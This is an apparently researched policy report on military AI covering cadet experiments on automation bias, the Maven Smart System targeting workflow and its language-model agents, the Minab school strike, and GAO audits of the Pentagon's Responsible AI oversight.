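Kahn, who also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, and Horowitz then ran the same experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at the US Military Academy, where 236 cadets completed it in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These people came from all nine countries, not just the United States.

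The error rates in the table come only from the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, an essential feature was hidden, so participants could not check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Score for AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
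| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The public showed more than twice as much automation bias as the cadets. The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap. But the cadets made only 20 of these errors in total, so their exact rate is uncertain.

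The apparent tie on algorithm aversion is much less informative, because the study provides little evidence about how much either group distrusted AI. Kahn and colleagues counted a participant as averse to algorithms whenever the AI's advice was right and the participant did not switch answers. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, about 44 percent of them (roughly 520) with AI advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly all of those with advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

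The experiment also gave participants no chance to make errors of omission, such as failing to act when no alarm sounds.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. All cadets study military technology and decision-making, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets also took testing into account, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. In the comparison group, the description made almost no difference.

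AI training is a less likely explanation because, after the adjustment, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, even though the cadets' scores were much higher. The advantage was associated with being at West Point, which could reflect broader military training, the academy's selection of students, or greater effort from people who expect to do such work one day. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the airplane task does not depend on knowing about technology.

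Skill at the task probably matters too. In the practice rounds, the public did barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been a reasonable choice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this concern, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

The cadets do not represent the armed forces as a whole, either. They all came from one course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval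 War Colleges, but about what shapes their trust in AI. Their answers may differ from how they behave when its advice is wrong.

### When soldiers distrust the software

A larger military experiment found the opposite problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiment found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

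The two studies can both be right. The cadets identified pictures in a course survey, while the Israeli personnel considered strikes that could kill bystanders. People may be more cautious about a machine's advice when lives are at stake. That caution is useful if the recommendation is bad, but it could lead to more deaths if the software is more accurate than the officer.

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing as well as a good one, so less aversion to AI advice is not always an improvement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output themselves, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. In DASH, the software's reasons gave battle managers more confidence in its rankings. The Air Force would need to find out whether the reasons also increased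 confidence in rankings that were wrong.

Experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre led the researchers to raise a third possibility, that military personnel may not pay attention to AI advice at all.

### Would officers catch the bad plans?

The two sets of results come from different experiments, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If software produces 1,000 plans and 97 percent are usable, 30 are bad. If officers accept bad advice 8.3 percent of the time, as the cadets did, they would accept only two or three of those 30. People working without the software would produce 520 bad plans at the DASH participants' rate. Even with no review, the software would leave far fewer bad plans than people would, which is a strong argument for using it if its score holds up in combat.

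The part of the calculation about review is much weaker, because the cadets had advantages that a battle manager would not. They answered before seeing the AI's answer. A battle manager who did the same would spend about 19 minutes making a plan and lose most of the time the software saves. The cadets could also check the advice in seconds using a guide to the airplanes' features, whereas checking a battle plan might mean working out fuel, timing and the limits of another service's weapons.

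The 8.3 percent also leaves out rounds in which the cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it. In a real operation, the bad plan would go ahead in that case too. This could happen often in battle planning, since more than half of the plans people made in DASH were unusable. Judging a plan can be easier than making one, but the software is attractive mainly because it suggests options reviewers don't know well. One sergeant said after the July 2025 round that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he might also be unprepared to notice when the software misused one.

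Bad advice was also common in the airplane experiments, making up about half of all recommendations. Users have much less reason to stay alert when a tool is right 97 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Rovira and colleagues' targeting simulation had similar results. As the tools improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but each one may be harder to catch.

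Reviewers would also have little time to check the options. In the July 2025 round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. At that pace, a reviewer would have about three minutes to choose among about 300 options for each problem. A reviewer who looked at only the top three would have about a minute for each and would depend on the software to have ranked the options well. With ten minutes of checking, the whole job would still take much less time than the human teams' 19 minutes, but commanders would have to accept a smaller gain in speed.

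The Air Force could measure how well people review AI plans by planting flawed ones in a future DASH round and counting how many the operators approve. Planting them would be necessary because a tool that is 97 percent accurate would produce, on average, less than one bad first choice in a 20-problem session. The Air Force should also count the good plans that operators reject, because otherwise an operator who rejected every plan would get a perfect score.

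### What training could do

The evidence that AI training improves review is encouraging but indirect, because none of the published airplane experiments trained people in AI and then measured the difference. The nine-country results even suggest that a short course could backfire by giving wary beginners just enough knowledge to become overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time, and someone who takes a course on how AI fails may not behave like someone who picked up a little knowledge from the news.

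Using the tools also builds trust, whether or not they deserve it. Nguyen began DASH as a skeptic and came to trust the software after seeing that it gave her a good foundation. Her trust was a reasonable response to good results, but a battle manager who has seen only good results has had no practice at spotting a flawed plan, such as one that sends an infrared weapon into cloud.

The Army could test this directly by randomly assigning cadets to take AI instruction before or after the airplane task. It could give some cadets practice with flawed advice and others only lectures, then compare how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected good advice. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so most of the time would go to the instruction.

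## Maven Smart System and the targeting workflow

The Air Force's trials used prototypes and unclassified data. Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir builds for the DoD, does similar work in war. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

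Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the DoD started in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Project Maven still includes other work, such as the models that recognize objects in images. Maven Smart System, which officials often call simply Maven, is the software people use to view the results and act on them.

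### From a sensor to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. Going by CSIS's account of the DoD's public demonstrations, and by ordinary targeting practice where that account is thin, the launcher would pass through seven steps:

1. **Collection.** Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
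2. **Detection.** A computer-vision model searches the video and draws a yellow box around the launcher.
3. **Validation.** An analyst checks the box and confirms or corrects the label.
4. **Nomination.** Someone on the targeting staff proposes the launcher as a target, with the evidence for what it is and why it matters.
5. **Matching.** An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
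6. **Approval.** A person with the authority to do so chooses a weapon and orders the strike.
7. **Assessment.** Sensors watch the site, and staff judge whether the strike worked.

| Step | What the software does by itself | What it recommends | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines the feeds | | Where to point the sensors |
| Detection | Searches the images | A label, such as "launcher" | |
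| Validation | Displays the box and the footage | | Whether the label is right |
| Nomination | Carries the detection forward | | Whether the object is a lawful and worthwhile target |
| Matching | Calculates distance, time and fuel | A ranked list of weapons | Which weapon to use |
| Approval | Passes on the order | | Whether to strike |
| Assessment | Shows new footage | | Whether to strike again |

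Because a person selects each target, the DoD can treat Maven as outside the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons.

Validation and nomination require different evidence. An analyst can usually see from the video whether a truck is carrying a launcher. It is much harder to tell from a building's roof who is inside, so the staff rely on records of what the building is for. If the record is wrong, the strike can hit the wrong target even when the model finds the right building, the analyst confirms it, and the algorithm picks a suitable missile.

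Maven saves the most work by putting all seven steps on one screen. Stanley said the same job used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. A shared platform also removes some chances for error, such as mistyping a coordinate while copying it between systems.

### What language models add

Computer vision can mark a launcher in an image but can't answer questions about it. Language models let analysts ask those questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action. With this last use, the software moves from analyzing information to choosing what to do, which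 Parasuraman and colleagues would automate only to a moderate level.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists several tools based on language models. Maven Threads answers questions about documents a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organization's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people build, test and release functions without writing code. A separate feature includes a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which could speed up a slow approval process.

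Staff can therefore build their own AI tools on the platform they use for targeting, much as clerks do on GenAI.mil for office work. Suppose an officer builds an agent that reads every report on a warehouse and writes a one-paragraph summary for whoever approves the strike. If the agent leaves out a report that a business now stores grain there, the strike could be a mistake even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

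Agents are also moving closer to target selection. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reported that concerns about the governance of such agents persist.

The gains in speed may be large, but the evidence for them is weak. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 50 minutes would now take one minute. CSIS repeats the claim without explaining how anyone measured the gains.

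### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

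Even if Maven deserves only part of the credit, a hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable. A small cell is easier to move and hide, and it frees people for other work. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, in which the enemy was trying to hide and US forces' mistakes had real consequences. The smaller cell also had the benefit of twenty years of improvements in drones and networks. The quoted passage doesn't define "performance", so it is unclear whether the smaller cell was equally accurate or only equally fast. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same targets, one with Maven and one without, and measure both wrong nominations and time taken.

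The second piece of evidence comes from the war with Iran, where CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. CSIS doesn't identify the earlier campaign it used for comparison. In Tech Policy Press, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment went further, arguing that bombing at that pace would have been impossible without AI.

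The pace fell quickly after the first day. US forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, according to Völkerrechtsblog, which leaves about 330 a day after the first. Stanley's total implies a similar pace for the rest of the 38 days. This suggests that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The number of aircraft and missiles within range also limits how many targets a military can strike, whatever software it uses.

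Neither the exercise nor the war provides an error rate. A count of targets struck includes any that US forces should not have struck.

### Minutes per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each one depends on how many people share the work. If *n* people are on duty around the clock and forces strike *T* targets a day, they can spend an average of 24*n*/*T* person-hours reviewing each target.

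The DoD does not appear to have published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the staffing levels here are assumptions. The middle row represents a cell the size of the one in Scarlet Dragon, working two 12-hour shifts.

| People on duty at any time | First day (1,000 targets) | 38-day average (342 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

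These are upper limits, since they assume that staff do nothing but review targets. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer in the ten-person team must each examine every target, each gets less than five minutes per target. Adding analysts does not help if every target still goes to one commander, who has 86 seconds for each.

Before a war, ten people working 12 hours a day for 60 days could spend more than seven hours reviewing each of 1,000 targets. For fixed sites such as bases and factories, the first-day figures therefore mainly measure the time left for a final check. That check still matters because a building's use can change after planners review it. A launcher that appears during the fighting will have had no earlier review.

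Striking more targets also produces more mistakes when the error rate stays the same. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day hits one wrong target, while a force that strikes 1,000 hits ten. The second force would need an error rate of 0.1 percent to hit only one. Commanders might reply that a faster campaign ends sooner and kills fewer people overall, but they would need to show that speed was what shortened the campaign.

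### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that investigators had counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

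There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missile. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing US military investigation had found this, which undercut President Trump's claim that Iran could be to blame. Just Security noted that video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting an Iranian naval facility next to the school on the same day, and that no other country in the war was known to operate Tomahawks. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the DoD's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

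Most accounts also agree that old intelligence contributed to the strike. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the strike may have resulted from outdated targeting data. The Washington Post's report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), described a probable intelligence error on the target list. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry traced the mistake to outdated target coding (the record of what the site was) at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

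In July, CNN cited three anonymous sources who described repeated warnings before the strike to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two said senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). While these sources blamed particular commanders, another official told reporters that the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps", according to Egypt Independent.

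The harshest official conclusion came from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report. The mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. It judged this reckless because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

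US officials have said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict, and in June Trump said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. Lawmakers demanded the DoD's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by mid-September the DoD had published none. It therefore remains in dispute whether commanders were reckless and how the false or outdated information got through so many reviews.

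Maven's role in the error is also unclear. According to Völkerrechtsblog, US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in the operation, and CSIS says Maven contributed to the first day's strikes. Neither fact shows that Maven put the school on the list or made anyone less likely to notice the mistake. According to Just Security, investigators were reportedly examining in March whether the error came from human analysis, an AI-assisted targeting system or both, though officials called an AI error unlikely.

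Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether an AI mistook a school for a military target is too narrow a question. AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgments. For example, a faster workflow can lead to a strike based on an old record before anyone has time to question the record. This mechanism is plausible in general, but showing that it operated in Minab would require records of who reviewed the target, when, and what they saw.

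If CNN's sources are right, one useful safeguard would have been to hold back any site whose use nobody had confirmed recently, which requires no AI. If, for example, 200 of 1,000 targets had old records and each took an hour to recheck, ten analysts would need 20 hours. That would be a long delay on the first day of a war but a minor one in the weeks before it.

### One platform for every command

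In a memo of March 9, 2026, nine days after the war began, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. The memo gave the CDAO 30 days to take over Maven's management. Software that troops depend on in combat needs a reliable budget, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg as saying the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing".

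CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) summarizes an April report on the transition, which had a tight schedule. It is unclear whether the DoD met the September deadline. The DoD's fiscal year 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

In 2024 the DoD signed a contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command was using it. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps then expanded its licenses from October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand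 Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*) and opened Maven to all its commands and organizations (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Much less is public about training. Mazol's figures show how many people use Maven, but not how many of them have learned to validate a detection or recognize a bad recommendation. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa called for more AI education across the armed forces and specialized training for targeting personnel (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

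Users need different training depending on their task. Someone who only looks at the map needs to know how old its information is. An analyst who validates detections needs practice with images that the model labels wrongly, and an officer who approves strikes needs to know which facts on the screen nobody has checked. A command could require each user to pass a test on their task before giving them an account with permission to do it.

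A common platform makes such training easier to organize. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An analyst moving between two commands that use Maven should find a familiar screen, unlike a sailor moving between the Navy's destroyers. But a fault in the shared software, or in a database that feeds it, can reach every command at once.

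Feinberg's memo describes AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of the DoD's plan to link sensors and weapons across the services and allied forces. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that the DoD lacked a framework to guide that plan and had not specified how to track progress toward its goals. Permanent funding does not fix this, and it removes one occasion for asking whether Maven is accurate enough, because the DoD has to keep justifying a program that competes for money each year.

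### Dependence on one language model

Maven's language tools had relied on a single supplier, Anthropic, whose model Claude powered them. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. During a dispute over Anthropic's contract limits, the DoD labeled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which required contractors to remove Claude from products they used in their DoD work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

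The DoD had therefore ordered the removal of a component that its forces were reportedly using in a war, before it had a replacement ready. Emil Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said he could not easily switch on other models because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

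Palantir says its software can work with many models, which should make a replacement easier to install. But an agent that summarizes intelligence well with one model may leave out different facts with another, even if its instructions stay the same. Staff would need to rerun their tests on every agent that affects targeting, which they can only do if they kept the tests. Having several approved models would reduce the risk of losing the service, but staff would have to test these agents with each model.

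The DoD also depends on Palantir, which integrates the whole platform. Replacing Palantir would probably be harder than replacing a language model, since users would have to learn new software and engineers would have to reconnect hundreds of data sources.

### Does the time saved go into judgment?

Supporters argue that Maven improves human judgment by taking over tedious work. The DoD collects far more imagery than people can review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality."

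An analyst who spends 3 percent of a 12-hour shift on analysis has about 22 minutes for it. If Maven cut information gathering to half the shift, the analyst would have six hours for analysis, more than 16 times as much. A command could use that time to examine each target more carefully, compare sources analysts previously had no time to open, and look for reasons not to strike.

The time Maven saves could also go toward striking more targets or employing fewer people, and the DoD's success stories describe these uses. If Cukor's estimate held for the 2003 targeting cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Even if the 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon cell spent every minute on analysis, they would have done a third as much human analysis for the same output. Cukor's percentages are rough, many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts, and software now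 does some of the analysis. Still, the claim that Maven gives people more time to think is hard to reconcile with the claim that it lets 20 people replace 2,000.

Critics warn that approval can become a formality. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing in September. Mysyshyn said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that such speed makes it hard to establish afterward whether anyone exercised judgment. The experiments on trust in AI advice support part of this concern, since even cadets who could check the advice sometimes followed it when it was wrong.

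Approval can be a formality in manual targeting too. An officer in 2003 who signed a list that hundreds of strangers had compiled from printouts may have understood less about each target than an officer who can now open the footage with a click. Maven makes it easier to check a target carefully, but whether anyone does so depends on how many targets the commander expects by the end of the shift.

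According to Oliverio, Chapa wanted policymakers to worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. The audit question is the easiest to apply to Maven. Because reviewers work on screen, the DoD could record how long they spend on each nomination, which evidence they open and how many nominations they reject. If rejections fall as the pace rises, the nominations may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking them. A separate team could find out which by re-examining a random sample of the approved targets without a deadline.

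## What auditors found in ten military uses of AI

The DoD has few staff whose job is to check AI, and it would need them to test the busiest agents on GenAI.mil or re-examine a sample of the targets approved in Maven. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined ten uses of AI in different parts of the department, as well as the offices that are supposed to coordinate their oversight. It is the best public evidence of how consistently the DoD applies its own safeguards, though a missing safeguard does not prove that a system has made mistakes.

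### One system from each of ten components

GAO surveyed five military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps), three defense agencies and two combatant commands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Each answered questions about a single use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and gives the fullest breakdown of the answers:

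| Answer about the selected use | Components, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had established, or begun to establish, an oversight body in guidance | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 (the other 4 had not) |
| Said that no requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

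Components did best at creating committees and worse on the details of the AI systems. Writing guidance that sets up an oversight body is easier than working out how a particular target recognizer could fail.

The answers about requirements matter most for deciding when to automate, because developers build to the requirements and testers check against them. The tenets are the broad goals of Responsible AI, the DoD's approach to making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful. One of them is warfighter trust. If no requirement reflects the tenets, a contractor could deliver everything the DoD ordered without showing when an operator should doubt the system. But respondents judged for themselves whether requirements "matched" the tenets, and some of the four systems may have had suitable requirements for reliability or training under other names.

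The three components that did not know about monitoring may have described systems that were far from deployment. Even so, someone has to plan for monitoring early, because it requires a record of what the software predicted and what turned out to be true. The DoD's reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life. Performance can decline over time. For example, a target recognizer may become less accurate after the enemy repaints its trucks.

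A system may have no identified risks because it is harmless or because nobody looked for any. The Navy's fault database contained no reports about the *McCain*'s steering system before the collision, although the ship's officers already considered the system a major problem. GAO had also earlier assessed nine of the DoD's high-level AI strategies and plans, and found that five left out risk and the other four addressed it only partly.

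GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The survey closed before GenAI.mil opened and before the January 2026 strategy required every component to move faster. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, but the survey answers mostly describe oversight before these changes.

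### Closed models and classified networks

Some components described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the most dangerous work takes place. The Air Force reported that companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models.

Buyers who cannot see inside a model can still test its outputs. White House guidance on buying AI recommends that agencies test with data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles what the system will process in use. For a classified system, that data would usually be classified too, so testers would need tools on the classified network, where the Marine Corps said such tools were missing. Opaque models are therefore hardest to check in classified settings, where a mistake could do the most harm.

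### A council that stopped meeting

The CDAO writes guidance on Responsible AI and the components carry it out. This division makes sense because a supply agency knows its own work better than a central office, but the components have to share what they learn. The Responsible AI Working Council has been their forum for this since May 2021.

CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure. Most of GAO's survey took place during this gap, so respondents unsure how to monitor a system had no working council to ask.

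The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again." The earlier lapse is also a reason for caution about the nine components whose guidance includes oversight bodies, because a body can formally exist for months without doing anything.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. According to GAO, the division's job is to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers.

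The DoD had counted 378 uses of AI by then. If the three employees divided these equally and did nothing else, each use would get less than two working days a year. A full staff of ten could give each about six days, which is still too little for serious testing. Either way, the components would have to do most of the checking, so a council where they can compare methods would be more valuable.

### Twenty-nine unfinished efforts

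The DoD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 lines of effort, and CDAO records showed 29 of them incomplete in April 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the DoD's published targets:

| Fiscal year | Target | Lines of effort needed, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56% | 36 |
| 2025 | 76% | 49 |
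| 2026 | 84% | 54 |

About a year and a half after fiscal year 2024 ended, the DoD had finished 35, one short of its target for that year. To meet the 2026 target, it needed to finish 19 more by September 30.

The tally counts all 64 efforts equally, although some are much harder than others. One of the first that the DoD completed was for components to name or hire people to lead Responsible AI, while a toolkit with standard contract language on testing and monitoring was still in development in September 2025. Bureaucracy Times also reported that the CDAO tracked completed tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself, so completing all 64 would not show that the DoD's AI had become more trustworthy.

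Some of the unfinished work may no longer be worth doing, since the plan predates ChatGPT. The DoD's leaders have also changed what they want from Responsible AI, and now require models without vendors' limits on lawful military uses. The DoD could reasonably replace the plan, but it would then need to decide which of the 29 efforts to keep.

Finishing the useful ones could help the DoD get the speed it wants. The 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. The USS *Mason* is a good example of why that might be true, since its crew did not act on failure predictions partly because some of the algorithms were wrong.

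GAO recommended that the DoD give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The DoD agreed with both recommendations in an email. GAO lists both as open and did not set a completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

### The CDAO's new boss

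On August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. It had reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first directed the CDAO's predecessor, thought the force would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority."

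Feinberg's memo gave the opposite rationale, to put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official and deliver systems faster. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil since then suggests that Shanahan's fear about AI as a whole was misplaced. But oversight remains a concern, because the under secretary now supervises both the staff who promote AI and the small division that is supposed to check it, and also sets up the board that can waive testing requirements. One official can settle disputes between speed and caution quickly, but may do so without hearing from anyone independent.

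Some of the office's problems predated the reorganization. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the CDAO needed to act on AI strategy and policy "to ensure effective governance going forward."

### Does the count include staff-built agents?

CDAO officials said the 378 uses came from the data available in February 2026. They were seeking more information and thought the true number was probably higher. For an earlier audit, GAO had selected cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The newer count could be higher because of more use of AI, better counting or a different definition.

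The February count cannot include the 103,000 agents that staff built on GenAI.mil, because Agent Designer was not available until March. Whether a later count should include them depends on what the DoD treats as one use. GAO describes a use case as a specific scenario in which people employ AI. An agent that turns training notes into after-action reports would seem to qualify, as would one that estimates what an operation will require.

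The total would be more than 270 times as large if the DoD counted every agent, and it would include thousands that hardly anyone runs. If the DoD counted only platforms, GenAI.mil would be a single entry, just as one target recognizer would be, and an auditor choosing systems from that list could easily miss an agent that had spread to hundreds of offices.

Older automations raise the same difficulty. The DoD had more than 600 in 2022, so the list of 378 must leave out or combine many of them. It makes sense to leave some out, because a scripted bot that copies invoice numbers may not be AI. But a faulty bot can still do damage, and a list of only AI will not help anyone find it.

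### Lessons that buyers did not write down

Components buying AI could learn from earlier buyers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies. Four were the DoD's: an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for an Army combat vehicle, an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure, and the part of Maven that analyzes images. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it.

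Officials told GAO that the DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed. They have since started adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several companies small contracts to try out their software before committing to larger purchases.

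This history partly supports the DoD's preference for starting fast. Maven's managers learned what to ask for by using early versions, and writing good requirements from scratch might have taken them years. But a new program has to repeat their mistakes if nobody passes the lessons on. Every component that had to propose AI projects under the January 2026 strategy would have benefited from contract terms that Maven had already tested.

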